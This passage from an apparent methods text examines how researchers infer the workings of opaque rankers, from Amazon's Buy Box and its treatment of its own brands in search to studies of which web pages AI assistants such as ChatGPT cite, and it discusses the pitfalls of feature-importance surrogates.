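Price may also indicate the kind of seller. Chen and colleagues identified 543 sellers who probably used software to adjust their prices automatically. Most of those who followed the lowest price stayed within a dollar of it. Sellers with such software also had much more feedback than others, and they won the Buy Box more often even when someone else was cheaper. A price close to the lowest could partly indicate an established seller with fast shipping or few returns, neither of which was an input to the forest.

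#### Amazon as a shipper and as a seller

Many sellers pay Amazon to store and ship their goods, and they widely believe that this helps them win the Buy Box. The score of 0.02 is only weak evidence against this belief, because impurity importance tends to understate yes-or-no features. Chen and colleagues also collected the pages without logging in to Amazon Prime, the membership program that offers free fast shipping on these goods. They acknowledge that Amazon's shipping may matter more for Prime members, who made up an estimated 20% to 40% of customers.

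Whether Amazon is the seller is also a yes-or-no feature, and it is true for at most one offer per product, yet it scored 0.10. The researchers caution that this does not necessarily mean Amazon biased the algorithm in its own favor. They could not measure sales volume, which Amazon's documentation lists among the criteria. If Amazon sells more than its competitors, the feature's score may reflect sales volume.

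The score could also be too low. Amazon has no customer feedback as a seller, so researchers have to choose values for it. In *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026) followed earlier work and gave Amazon 100% positive feedback and a million ratings. A forest can then distinguish Amazon by its amount of feedback, so part of Amazon's advantage counts toward the importance of feedback.

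An importance of 0.10 also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Gleason and colleagues cite a study by Devesh Raval that expressed the advantage in terms of price and found that even an outside seller with a million ratings and 100% positive feedback faced a 46% price penalty relative to Amazon. That figure is useful to a seller, although unrecorded differences between Amazon and other sellers may also affect it.

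### When the Buy Box disappears

Amazon sometimes features no offer and removes the Buy Box, which is known as suppression. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon in 2023, argues that this punishes sellers whose products are cheaper on other websites. Amazon says suppression protects customers from bad offers.

Gleason and colleagues collected hourly data on 17,754 products for eight weeks in 2024, together with prices from 59,301 competing websites. They used regressions, rather than a surrogate, to estimate how particular events changed a product's chance of losing its Buy Box in a given hour, which was about 0.08% on average.

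| Event or condition | Change in the hourly chance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The featured offer disappears and no equally good offer remains | +4.8 |
| The featured seller raises the price by 10% or more | +4.3 |
| The featured seller raises the price by 5% to 10% | +1.9 |
| Walmart is cheaper than every offer on Amazon | +0.2 |
| Amazon is one of the sellers | −0.6 |

Like the forest's results, these suggest that prices on Amazon itself matter a great deal and that sellers do not compete with Amazon on equal terms. But the forest predicted which offer wins, whereas the regressions estimate when no offer wins. Chen and colleagues collected no prices from other websites, so a cheaper price at Walmart could not have appeared in the forest's ranking.

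The regressions compare each product with itself at other times, so lasting differences between products, such as quality, cancel out. The timing of price changes is further evidence. The lowest price on Amazon was 6% below its usual level in the 12 hours before suppression and jumped to 9% above it in the hour suppression began, while competitors' prices stayed within 1% of their usual levels. Chen and colleagues could have made similar comparisons with their 25-minute data, for example by training a forest to predict when the winner changes.

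The estimate for Amazon as a seller comes from products that Amazon starts or stops selling, so it may partly reflect other changes that happen at the same time, such as changes in available stock. A reduction of 0.6 points is larger than the average risk, so it cannot apply to every product in every hour. The regressions explain only about 10% of the variation in suppression, which would be poor fidelity for a surrogate. This matters less here because a regression can estimate an event's average effect without predicting every case.

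The researchers also measured how suppression affects a product's place in search results by comparing 644 suppressions that lasted at least 48 hours with similar products that kept their Buy Box. In searches for the product by name, the suppressed product fell by about 18% of the length of the results list within an hour, and by 29% within a day. An audit of Amazon's search ranking therefore omits an input if it does not record which products have a Buy Box.

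### Which product comes first in a search

Amazon sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and has agreements with other companies to sell some brands only on its website. It calls both groups "our brands". The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) tested whether these products rank higher in search results.

The reporters ran 11,342 popular searches on one day in January 2021 and kept the 3,492 whose first page included at least one of Amazon's brands. Products labeled as sponsored held the top spot in 60% of these searches. Amazon's brands held it in 19.5% but filled only 5.8% of all positions. Competing brands held the top spot in 20.8% and filled 76.9% of all positions.

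To find out what distinguished the top product, the reporters paired the first and second unsponsored products on the same page, which gave them 1,415 pairs. They trained a forest of 500 trees, each at most three splits deep, to predict which product in a pair came first. Guessing would be right half the time. The seven features included a random number as a control. The reporters then measured each feature's drop-column importance.

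| Feature removed | Accuracy | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Amazon brand | 63.5% | 9.7 |
| Number of reviews | 69.9% | 3.3 |
| Star rating | 71.9% | 1.3 |
| Shipped by Amazon | 71.9% | 1.3 |
| Among the most-clicked products | 72.2% | 1.0 |
| Random number | 72.3% | 0.9 |
| Sold by Amazon | 72.4% | 0.8 |

Removing the random number lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, so only brand and possibly the number of reviews had effects distinguishable from chance. The reporters averaged each accuracy over ten test sets of about 140 pairs, and the standard deviation between test sets was 2.6 to 4.7 points. The averages are therefore uncertain by roughly 1 point, which is too much to establish the order of the last five features in the table.

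The feature for whether Amazon sells the product ranked last in the table, but a forest that used only this feature was right 61.5% of the time, the best result for any single feature except brand. Amazon sells nearly all the products of its own brands, so brand status provides most of the same information. The reporters also collected the seller and shipper data two to four weeks after the search results, and any changes in between would have made both features look less important.

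Brand status was the best predictor of the seven. With brand status as its only feature, the forest was right 70.7% of the time, and adding the other six features raised that by only 2.5 points. Brand status also ranked first on the forest's built-in importance score and in the reporters' comparison of the top product with products further down the page.

### Two systems behind one page

The label "featured from our brands" appeared on 83.9% of the Amazon brands in the top spot. Amazon told The Markup that these labeled listings were "merchandising placements", not search results, and that it does not favor its store brands through search. If so, the forest learned from the mixed output of two systems, one that fills a special slot with Amazon's brands and another that ranks the remaining products.

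The published figures are consistent with this account. The labeled products held about 41% of the unsponsored top spots. Suppose that brand status always identifies the top product on those pages and is useless on the rest. A model that knows only brand status would be right about

$$0.41+0.59\times 0.5\approx 0.70$$

of the time, almost exactly the forest's 70.7%. The calculation assumes that the pairs came from the searches with an unsponsored top spot. There were about 1,407 of these, close to the 1,415 pairs. It also assumes that the second product was never another Amazon brand. The forest could therefore have reached its accuracy even if Amazon's ordinary ranking ignored brand completely.

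This doesn't prove that the ordinary ranking ignored it. When neither an ad nor a labeled product held the top spot, Amazon's brands held it about 13% of the time, compared with 7% of all unsponsored positions. The ranking may have favored them, or they may have had lower prices and more reviews.

The reporters could have tested this by training the forest only on pages without the special slot. The source code marked both the labeled products and ordinary ads as sponsored. The reporters removed the ads, which shoppers could see were sponsored, but kept the labeled products. The Markup's *Amazon Brands and Exclusives* contains the audit's data and code, so other researchers could still run this test.

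Amazon gave its brands the top spot far more often than their share of the page would suggest, whichever system chose the labeled products. The source code placed those products in a grid called "search results", where shoppers saw them. Amazon's reply matters more for the claim that the ranking algorithm itself uses brand status, for which the forest is much weaker evidence.

People can also override a ranking. In The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021), a former manager of Amazon's brands described a practice called "search seeding", in which employees gave a new Amazon product a competitor's search rank so that it appeared just below that competitor, usually for at least six months. He said Amazon no longer allowed this by the time he left in 2016. A surrogate trained on search results from that period would have modeled these manual placements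 together with the algorithm's rankings.

### Price and the choice of searches

The Markup left price out of its random forest because pack sizes differ and a higher price may reflect better materials. But Amazon's brands tend to be cheap, so the measured importance of brand status may partly reflect the effect of low prices.

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had 184 shoppers install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon displayed in 3,019 of their searches. In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon-brand products cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for other products, and had more than twice as many ratings. Within the same search, they ranked 6.2 positions higher than other products. A regression that adjusted for price, reviews, delivery, availability and relevance to the search term reduced this gap to 3.8 positions.

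Features that shoppers can see therefore explain more than a third of the advantage. The researchers added them all at once, so the share due to price is unknown. But leaving price out of the forest probably inflated the apparent importance of brand status. The remaining 3.8 positions could reflect favoritism or click and purchase rates, which only Amazon knew.

The regression also separates ads from other results, and the researchers treated "featured from our brands" as a label for advertised Amazon brands. This only partly solves the problem of two systems, because the regression assumes that all ads gain the same number of positions. If the "featured from our brands" slots are higher on the page than most ads, the difference will still count as an advantage for Amazon's brands.

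The forest's sample also excluded the 69% of searches with no Amazon brand on the first page. This raises the importance of brand status, which cannot separate two products when neither is an Amazon brand. A model using only brand status was right 70.7% of the time in searches where Amazon's brands appeared, but it would have been right about 56% of the time over all 11,342 searches, assuming that ads took the top spot equally often in the excluded searches. The restriction does not by itself create an advantage in the top spot, because if Amazon had ordered each page at random, an Amazon-brand product would have been no more likely than any other to appear there.

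### The change in October 2023

Joel Waldfogel points out that Amazon's brands may have qualities that researchers cannot observe, so he used a different approach. A gap in rank at one moment could reflect those qualities. They are a less likely explanation if the gap changes within a few weeks, since a product's appeal normally changes slowly.

For *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national websites from June 2023 to March 2024. He recorded about 150 results per search, or more than 8 million results. After adjusting for price, ratings, sponsorship and Prime eligibility, he found that Amazon's brands ranked about 30 positions higher than other products until October 2023, and about 20 positions higher afterward. The ranks of other common brands, such as Logitech and Samsung, stayed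 roughly the same.

The change came soon after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which subjects it to rules against favoring its own products, and after the FTC sued the company. It appeared in the United States and other countries as well as in the EU. About a quarter of it came from lower ranks for the same products, and the rest from a change in which of Amazon's products appeared among the top 150 results. Amazon was discontinuing some of its brands at the time, so Waldfogel checked that products still on sale had also become less likely to appear.

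This is stronger evidence than the forest's that Amazon treated its own brands differently from others, whether before the change, after it, or both. In March 2024 Amazon declared that its ranking models did not take into account whether a product was its own. Waldfogel argues that if this was true by then, the better ranks before October suggest that Amazon had been favoring its brands. He does not claim that the remaining 20-position advantage is favoritism. An earlier version, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024), reported an average advantage of 24 positions over the whole period, which does not show the change.

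The number of Amazon products in roughly the top 30 positions fell by about half, while their distribution further down stayed similar. A forest trained on all nine months without dates would not show this drop, and even with dates it would not show which of Amazon's systems had changed. A new ranking formula could have caused the drop, but so could a cut in special slots near the top. The regression adjusts for sponsored listings, but this helps only if the data marked the special slots as sponsored.

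### Do shoppers want what Amazon ranks first?

Ranking Amazon's brands highly could serve shoppers if they like those products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2024), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, ran an experiment to test whether they do. Participants shopped for everyday products such as batteries and socks and added their choices to a wishlist. For some participants, a browser extension hid Amazon's brands or a random set of products. The remaining products moved up to fill the gaps, so their ranks varied for reasons unrelated to their quality.

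The researchers then compared how often shoppers chose products at the same rank. If Amazon had placed its brands higher than shoppers' preferences justified, shoppers should have chosen them less often than other products at that rank. Instead, they chose Amazon's brands slightly more often, by 1.3 percentage points, or 0.7 after adjusting for price, reviews, delivery and other features. The draft, marked preliminary, therefore reported no evidence of favoritism in search, although it confirmed that Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products.

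This result is compatible with the forest's because the experiment used a different definition of favoritism. A ranking algorithm could add points for every Amazon brand and still pass the test if shoppers liked those brands enough. The test also takes shoppers' current preferences as given. Amazon's brands may attract shoppers partly because they have many reviews, and Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon can increase sales and reviews by showing its own products more often.

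Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay later reached a conclusion less favorable to Amazon. A 2025 revision of *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* dropped the test from the main text and instead estimated how much shoppers valued each product, including qualities missing from the data. Amazon's brands ranked about four positions higher than products with similar visible features, and still about two positions higher after the researchers accounted for the hidden qualities. Shoppers' preferences thus explained only part of the advantage, though the estimate depends on the researchers' model of how people choose. The paper discloses that Fradkin was about to join Amazon and that the researchers had completed the work before his appointment.

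Farronato and colleagues also simulated moving Amazon's brands down four positions. This reduced the value shoppers got from shopping by 0.33%, because some of them strongly preferred those brands. The simulation covers only the short run and does not estimate what competing sellers lose when Amazon's brands rank above theirs.

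## Studies of which web pages AI assistants cite

When an AI assistant such as ChatGPT searches the web, it runs several steps in a row, but the user sees only the answer and the pages it cites. Publishers want those citations, and an industry called generative engine optimization sells advice on how to get them. Four studies from 2026 tried to find out what distinguishes the pages that assistants cite. Three used gradient-boosted trees to rank features, and the fourth relied mainly on regression.

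### From a question to a citation

An assistant first decides whether to search at all. If it does, it rewrites the question into one or more search queries, retrieves a list of pages, and writes an answer that cites some of them. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, breaks down a page's chance of being cited accordingly:

$$\Pr(\text{cited})=\Pr(\text{search})\times\Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{search})\times\Pr(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

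Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed these steps in the data that ChatGPT's website sends to a user's browser. GPT-5.5 in Instant mode issued 1.5 queries per question on average and retrieved about 23 pages. None of its queries matched the user's question exactly. GPT-5.4 in Thinking mode issued 12 queries over about three rounds of searching.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet to OpenAI's API, which lists the pages a search returned. The model consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 citations were to pages that its own searches had retrieved. The model added a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28% of its search queries.

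A surrogate fitted to the final citations has to represent all of these steps, and a feature can help at one step and hurt at another. Suppose a publisher rewrites a page to make it easier to quote, but removes words the assistant searches for. Before the change, the assistant retrieves the page for 50% of questions and cites it in 20% of those cases, or 10% overall. Afterward, it retrieves the page for 20% of questions and cites it in 40% of those cases, or 8% overall. A surrogate trained on final citations would correctly show that the rewrite hurts slightly, while one trained only on retrieved pages would correctly show that it doubles the page's chance of being cited once it is retrieved.

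In SAGEO Arena, a simulated search system that Martinez describes, rewriting the main text of pages to attract citations made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results, and final citations fell by 6%.

### Pages that were retrieved but not cited

Many datasets contain only cited pages, because assistants display only those. A surrogate trained on them can predict how often an assistant cites a page, but it can't show why the assistant cites that page instead of another. If an assistant never cited pages behind a paywall, the data would contain no paywalled pages, and the paywall feature would get an importance of zero.

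Chen and Koudas found that the apparent importance of matching the question depended on which pages they compared. Among pages cited at least twice, a one-standard-deviation improvement in how well a page's best paragraph matched the questions was associated with 15.5% more citations than other pages on the same website received. When they compared cited pages on internet providers' websites with pages on those websites that no assistant had cited, the same improvement multiplied the odds of being cited by 11.9. A surrogate trained only on cited pages would greatly underestimate the importance of matching the question.

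Some pages go uncited because they never came up in a search, others despite coming up. Only retrieval records distinguish the two. They showed, for example, that ChatGPT's model often retrieved Reddit threads but seldom cited them. At the same search rank, a thread's odds of being cited were 0.3 times those of other pages.

### Predicting ChatGPT's citations from outside

Jiang and colleagues put 80 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, 20 times each. They had ChatGPT's own retrieval data but wanted to know whether an outsider could predict its citations without that data. They therefore used pages that Google or OpenAI's API returned for the same questions to train XGBoost to predict whether ChatGPT cited a page in any of the 20 runs.

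On held-out questions, the model had an AUC of 0.78 for both versions, meaning that it scored a cited page above an uncited page for the same question about 78% of the time. A fixed rule that merged several rankings without training reached 0.77, so the trees added little. Google and the API together returned only 28% of the pages that GPT-5.3 cited and 26% of those that GPT-5.5 cited, so the model's feature importances don't apply to the other three-quarters.

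The researchers used TreeSHAP to calculate each group of features' share of the total importance. Search rank's share was the largest, but it fell from 49.7% for GPT-5.3 to 34.9% for GPT-5.5. The combined share of two other groups, how often a page appeared in the API's results and how often the API cited it when it appeared, rose from 19.0% to 28.3%.

"Rank" here means a page's position in the results from Google and the API, not in ChatGPT's own list, so its smaller share for the newer ChatGPT does not show that the newer version relies less on search rank. A page's position in ChatGPT's own list predicted citations better for the newer version, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.56. The researchers also used a different API model for each version of ChatGPT, so the features changed along with the target. The newer API model's citations matched ChatGPT's more closely than the older one's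 did, while Google's results matched ChatGPT's citations less closely. Either change could reduce the share of rank even if ChatGPT treated its own search results as before. Jiang and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of a model update.

### How much an answer uses a page

Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, studied four Chinese assistants: Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They asked 614 questions through each assistant's website and app and collected 160,860 citations. Because the data contained only cited pages, the researchers predicted how much of a page's content the answer used, rather than whether the page was cited. A language model scored the similarity between page and answer, and the researchers used fixed cut-offs to divide the scores into nominal, general and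 deep use.

Their LightGBM model had an AUC of 0.85 for separating nominal use from the rest and 0.81 for identifying deep use. These figures may be too high for the same reason as in the Buy Box study. The researchers asked every question three times and, unlike Jiang and colleagues, do not describe keeping the repeats together when they divided the data.

The length of the page's text had the highest importance, at 24.0%, followed by site name at 15.5% and domain at 8.8%. A score combining measures of a website's standing in traditional search had only 4.5%. These importances are LightGBM's "gain", which is related to impurity importance and favors features with many values. Site name and domain carry nearly the same information, and together they account for 24.3%, about as much as length.

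In a separate check, the model also did almost as well without length, with its AUC falling from 0.801 to 0.794. Other features probably carry much of the same information, as in the earlier example of two copies of an applicant's income.

A second model predicted which brands from the cited pages the answer would name. These data did include rejected candidates, since answers named only 8.3% of the brands. The model had an AUC of 0.87, and the most important feature was the number of cited pages that mentioned the brand. Answers named 2.1% of brands found on one cited page and 59.9% of those found on at least 11. The second most important feature was the similarity between the page and the answer. This is partly circular because the researchers measured the similarity after the assistant had written the answer, and an answer that names a brand tends to resemble a page about that brand.

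### Counting citations

Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, collected about two million citations over six months from ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini. The questions concerned business software. They examined about 10,000 cited pages and predicted the logarithm of each page's citation count. Their main regression used 4,015 pages on the websites of their company's clients and those clients' competitors. They accepted a predictor only if it passed five tests:

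1. Its effect was statistically significant after correction for testing many features.
2. A regression method that drops weak predictors kept it in at least 60% of 200 random resamples.
3. It still had an effect after boosted trees had removed whatever the other features could predict.
4. Its estimated curve rose or fell steadily, or turned only once.
5. Its effect had the same direction in at least four of five versions of the data.

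The strongest page-level predictor of citations was the overlap in wording between a page and the full set of questions. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap was associated with about 30% more citations. FAQ sections and author biographies had no statistically clear effect. The result for page length is less settled because the text reports it as a significant predictor but the full table does not.

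The paper also gives two figures for the share of variation that all the features explain, 45% in the text and 39% in a table. Both come from the data used to fit the model, so neither measures fidelity on new cases.

Passing all five tests makes a result less likely to be due to chance or to one method's quirks. It protects less against an omitted input, because every test uses the same data. If well-funded editorial teams both match buyers' vocabulary and write better articles, word overlap could pass every test merely because it correlates with quality.

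Chen and Koudas used almost the same five tests on 90 days of daily answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Their main dataset had 396,188 citations, and a second one, about software for architecture and engineering firms, had 71,849. In the main dataset, a title and a paragraph that matched the questions passed all five tests, but FAQ blocks, summary boxes, author boxes and schema markup (hidden labels that describe a page's content to software) did not.

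All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT citations between pages on the same website. Across all three assistants, citation counts on odd and even days had a correlation of 0.82, so some pages consistently got more citations than others, and randomness was not the main reason for the low figure. How often a page appeared in the model's searches, and how often it was near the top, explained 32% of the same differences. An outsider with only the pages and their citation counts would not have this retrieval data, which was by far the best predictor.

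### When a website takes the credit

In Moore and Dunne's boosted trees, a feature for the website had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.381. Apart from word overlap, no page feature scored above 0.060. But the website feature was the average log citation count of the site's pages. Unless researchers leave a page's own count out of that average, it includes the number the trees have to predict. Zhen and colleagues guarded against this by calculating such averages from other parts of the data.

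Leaving the website out of the surrogate's inputs causes a different error. Suppose a large website has 100 pages with 20 citations each, and 80 of them have an FAQ block. A small website has 100 pages with 4 citations each, and 20 of them have an FAQ block. FAQ blocks have no effect on citations at either site. But pages with an FAQ block average 16.8 citations and pages without one average 7.2, because most FAQ blocks are on the large site. A surrogate without the website as an input will assign importance to FAQ blocks.

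Chen and Koudas found this pattern in real data. Pages with FAQ blocks had 18.1% more citations than pages without them when compared across websites, but 3.4% fewer when compared within the same website, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter.

To compare pages within websites, researchers can subtract each website's average from both the outcome and the features:

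$$y_{pw}-\bar y_w=(x_{pw}-\bar x_w)\,\beta+\text{error}$$

Here y is the log citation count of page p on website w, x is a feature such as having an FAQ block, and β is the feature's effect. Lasting differences between websites cancel out, as lasting differences between products did when researchers compared each Amazon product with itself. A tree ensemble could be trained on the same within-website differences.

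The two studies' results for page speed suggest that it is necessary to compare pages within the same website. When the researchers ignored which website a page came from, faster pages had fewer citations in Moore and Dunne's data and more in Chen and Koudas's. Within websites, both associations nearly disappeared.

However, a within-website comparison cannot detect the effect of a feature that hardly varies within a site. If every page on the large website had a title that answered a question and no page on the small one did, a surrogate could use either the title or the website to predict citations, and comparing pages within each site would not show which one mattered. This may be why no feature passed all five of Chen and Koudas's tests on the pages of internet providers, which build their sites from shared templates.

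The website itself may also affect whether AI assistants cite a page. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers posted articles on matched topics to different publishing platforms and found that the choice of platform affected whether AI search systems cited them.

Studies disagree about how much the website affects citations. Moore and Dunne conclude that most of the variation in citations lies between websites, while Chen and Koudas put that share at 13%. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Moore and Dunne's website feature explained 32% of the variation in the data used to build it, whereas the website explained 4% when Chen and Koudas predicted held-out pages.

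### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Pages compared | What the model predicts | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Pages returned by Google or OpenAI's API | Whether ChatGPT cites the page | Search rank |
| Zhen and colleagues | Cited pages | How much the answer uses the page | Text length, website |
| Moore and Dunne | Cited pages | Number of citations | Website, word overlap with questions |
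| Chen and Koudas | Cited pages, plus retrieved pages for ChatGPT | Number of citations | Retrieval, match with questions |

Some of these rankings differ because the models had different features. Search rank is the top feature only in studies that included it. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well a page's text matched the question, and rank may capture much of that effect, since search systems rank pages partly by relevance.

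The studies disagree about length because they predict different outcomes and compare different pages. Long pages contain more text for an answer to draw on, and perhaps more for the language model that scores similarity to match, but an assistant is not necessarily more likely to cite them. Chen and Koudas found no effect of length on citation counts within websites, and among retrieved pages of equal rank, ChatGPT's model cited shorter ones more often.

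The assistants also differ in what they cite. A well-matched title was associated with 16.8% more citations from Gemini but not from ChatGPT, which rewrites questions more heavily. Internet providers' own websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 17% of Gemini's. A surrogate trained on pooled citations would mostly reflect Gemini's behavior because Gemini supplied two-thirds of them.

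The pages an assistant cites can depend on how it is accessed. The pages that Qwen cited on its website and in its app overlapped by only 1.4% for the average question. Chen and Koudas studied a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, through OpenAI's API, which may not behave like the ChatGPT website. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the API returned only 23% of the pages that the website cited. Some of this gap is due to chance, since two runs of the same question on the website also retrieved quite different pages.

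### Experiments that changed the pages

The evidence from changing pages is strongest for schema markup. *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved* (Linehan, 2026) reports a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs. Pages that AI systems cited were almost three times as likely to have schema markup as pages they did not cite. A surrogate trained on those pages might well have ranked schema markup as important.

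Ahrefs then compared pages that added the markup with similar pages that never had it, over the 30 days before and after the change. Relative to the comparison pages, citations rose by 2.2% in ChatGPT and 2.4% in Google's AI Mode, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Citations fell by 4.6% in AI Overviews. This supports Chen and Koudas's finding that schema markup has no clear effect within websites. However, the publishers chose which pages to change, and every page already had many citations, so the markup might still help a page that no assistant has found.

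Experiments show that search rank sometimes affects which pages a model cites, but much less than raw citation rates suggest. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded GPT-5.4's searches for everyday questions. The model cited 85% of pages that first appeared at the top of a list and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. The researchers then swapped two pages that supported the same fact, kept the rest of the record the same, and had the model write the answer again. The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main test and had no effect in a second set of pairs.

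Chen and Koudas ran a similar test, placing each of eight sources in every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such difference. Most of the apparent effect of rank therefore seems to come from better pages ranking higher. A surrogate's importance score for rank would include this effect of page quality as well as any effect of position.

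The observational studies most consistently link citation to how well a page matches the question, but there is less direct evidence for this link. Martinez describes an earlier experiment in which models given conflicting sources favored the text that addressed the question most directly. In *What Gets Cited* (2026), six language models chose between two sources in 252,000 trials, and according to Martinez, relevance and position most affected which source they cited first. Both experiments gave the models their sources, so they did not test whether a better match helps an assistant find a page.

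Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, studied changes their company made to a live website. The company rewrote titles as questions and opening summaries as direct answers, added new pages, and merged duplicates. Visits from ChatGPT to the changed part of the site grew 6.1-fold in four months, but visits to the untouched part grew 3.5-fold. The researchers estimate that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82. However, jumps almost as large had occurred before the changes began, and a test that accounted for them was inconclusive (p = 0.16). The study also measured visits instead of citations and cannot separate the effect of the new titles from that of the other changes.

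Rewriting a page can increase citations once an assistant has retrieved it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers rewrote pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited, then told it to fetch them. It cited 48% of the rewritten pages, compared with 39% of the originals. Selvam and Ghosh found that adding headings and lists to a page added half a citation per answer, but they could not establish that it made the model more likely to cite the page at all.

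Across 45 studies, Martinez found good evidence that editing a page can change how an assistant uses it once retrieved, but found no technique that had a lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page. Gains can shrink when competitors make the same edits, and a surrogate trained before those edits would not predict the decline.

### How long the findings last

Researchers cannot assume that an AI assistant will stay the same throughout a study. Before Jiang and colleagues had finished collecting data, OpenAI withdrew two of the four ChatGPT settings they were studying. Two of their sessions also switched to a different model without notice.

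The pages an assistant cites change over time even when researchers do not switch models. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation in citations between pages on the same website persisted from one period to another. After ten weeks, 14% of the variation was still shared for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. Their measure of retrieval, taken mostly after the 90 days, explained 42% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations in the last days but only 14% in the first two weeks.

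Moore and Dunne tested whether the relationships they had found in data from before April 2026 would predict citations in April. The predictions explained only 1.8% of the variation. When they refitted the model to the April data, word overlap still had a positive effect, but it was little more than half as large. The effect of page age reversed, with older pages having more citations in the earlier period and fewer in April. The earlier result may partly reflect that newer pages had existed for only some of that period. Page age had passed all five tests, but none of them checked whether an effect lasted.

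Broad findings seem to last longer than exact rankings. How well a page matched the question mattered in both of Chen and Koudas's markets and in Moore and Dunne's earlier data, which came from a partly different set of assistants. FAQ blocks had no clear effect in any of the three when pages were compared within the same website. The percentages in an importance ranking are much less stable, as the fall from 49.7% to 34.9% shows. Anyone relying on such a ranking needs to know which model, interface and dates it covers, and to repeat the same questions after each model change. Each question also needs several runs, because when Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 write answers again from identical material, whether it cited a particular page changed 15% of the time.
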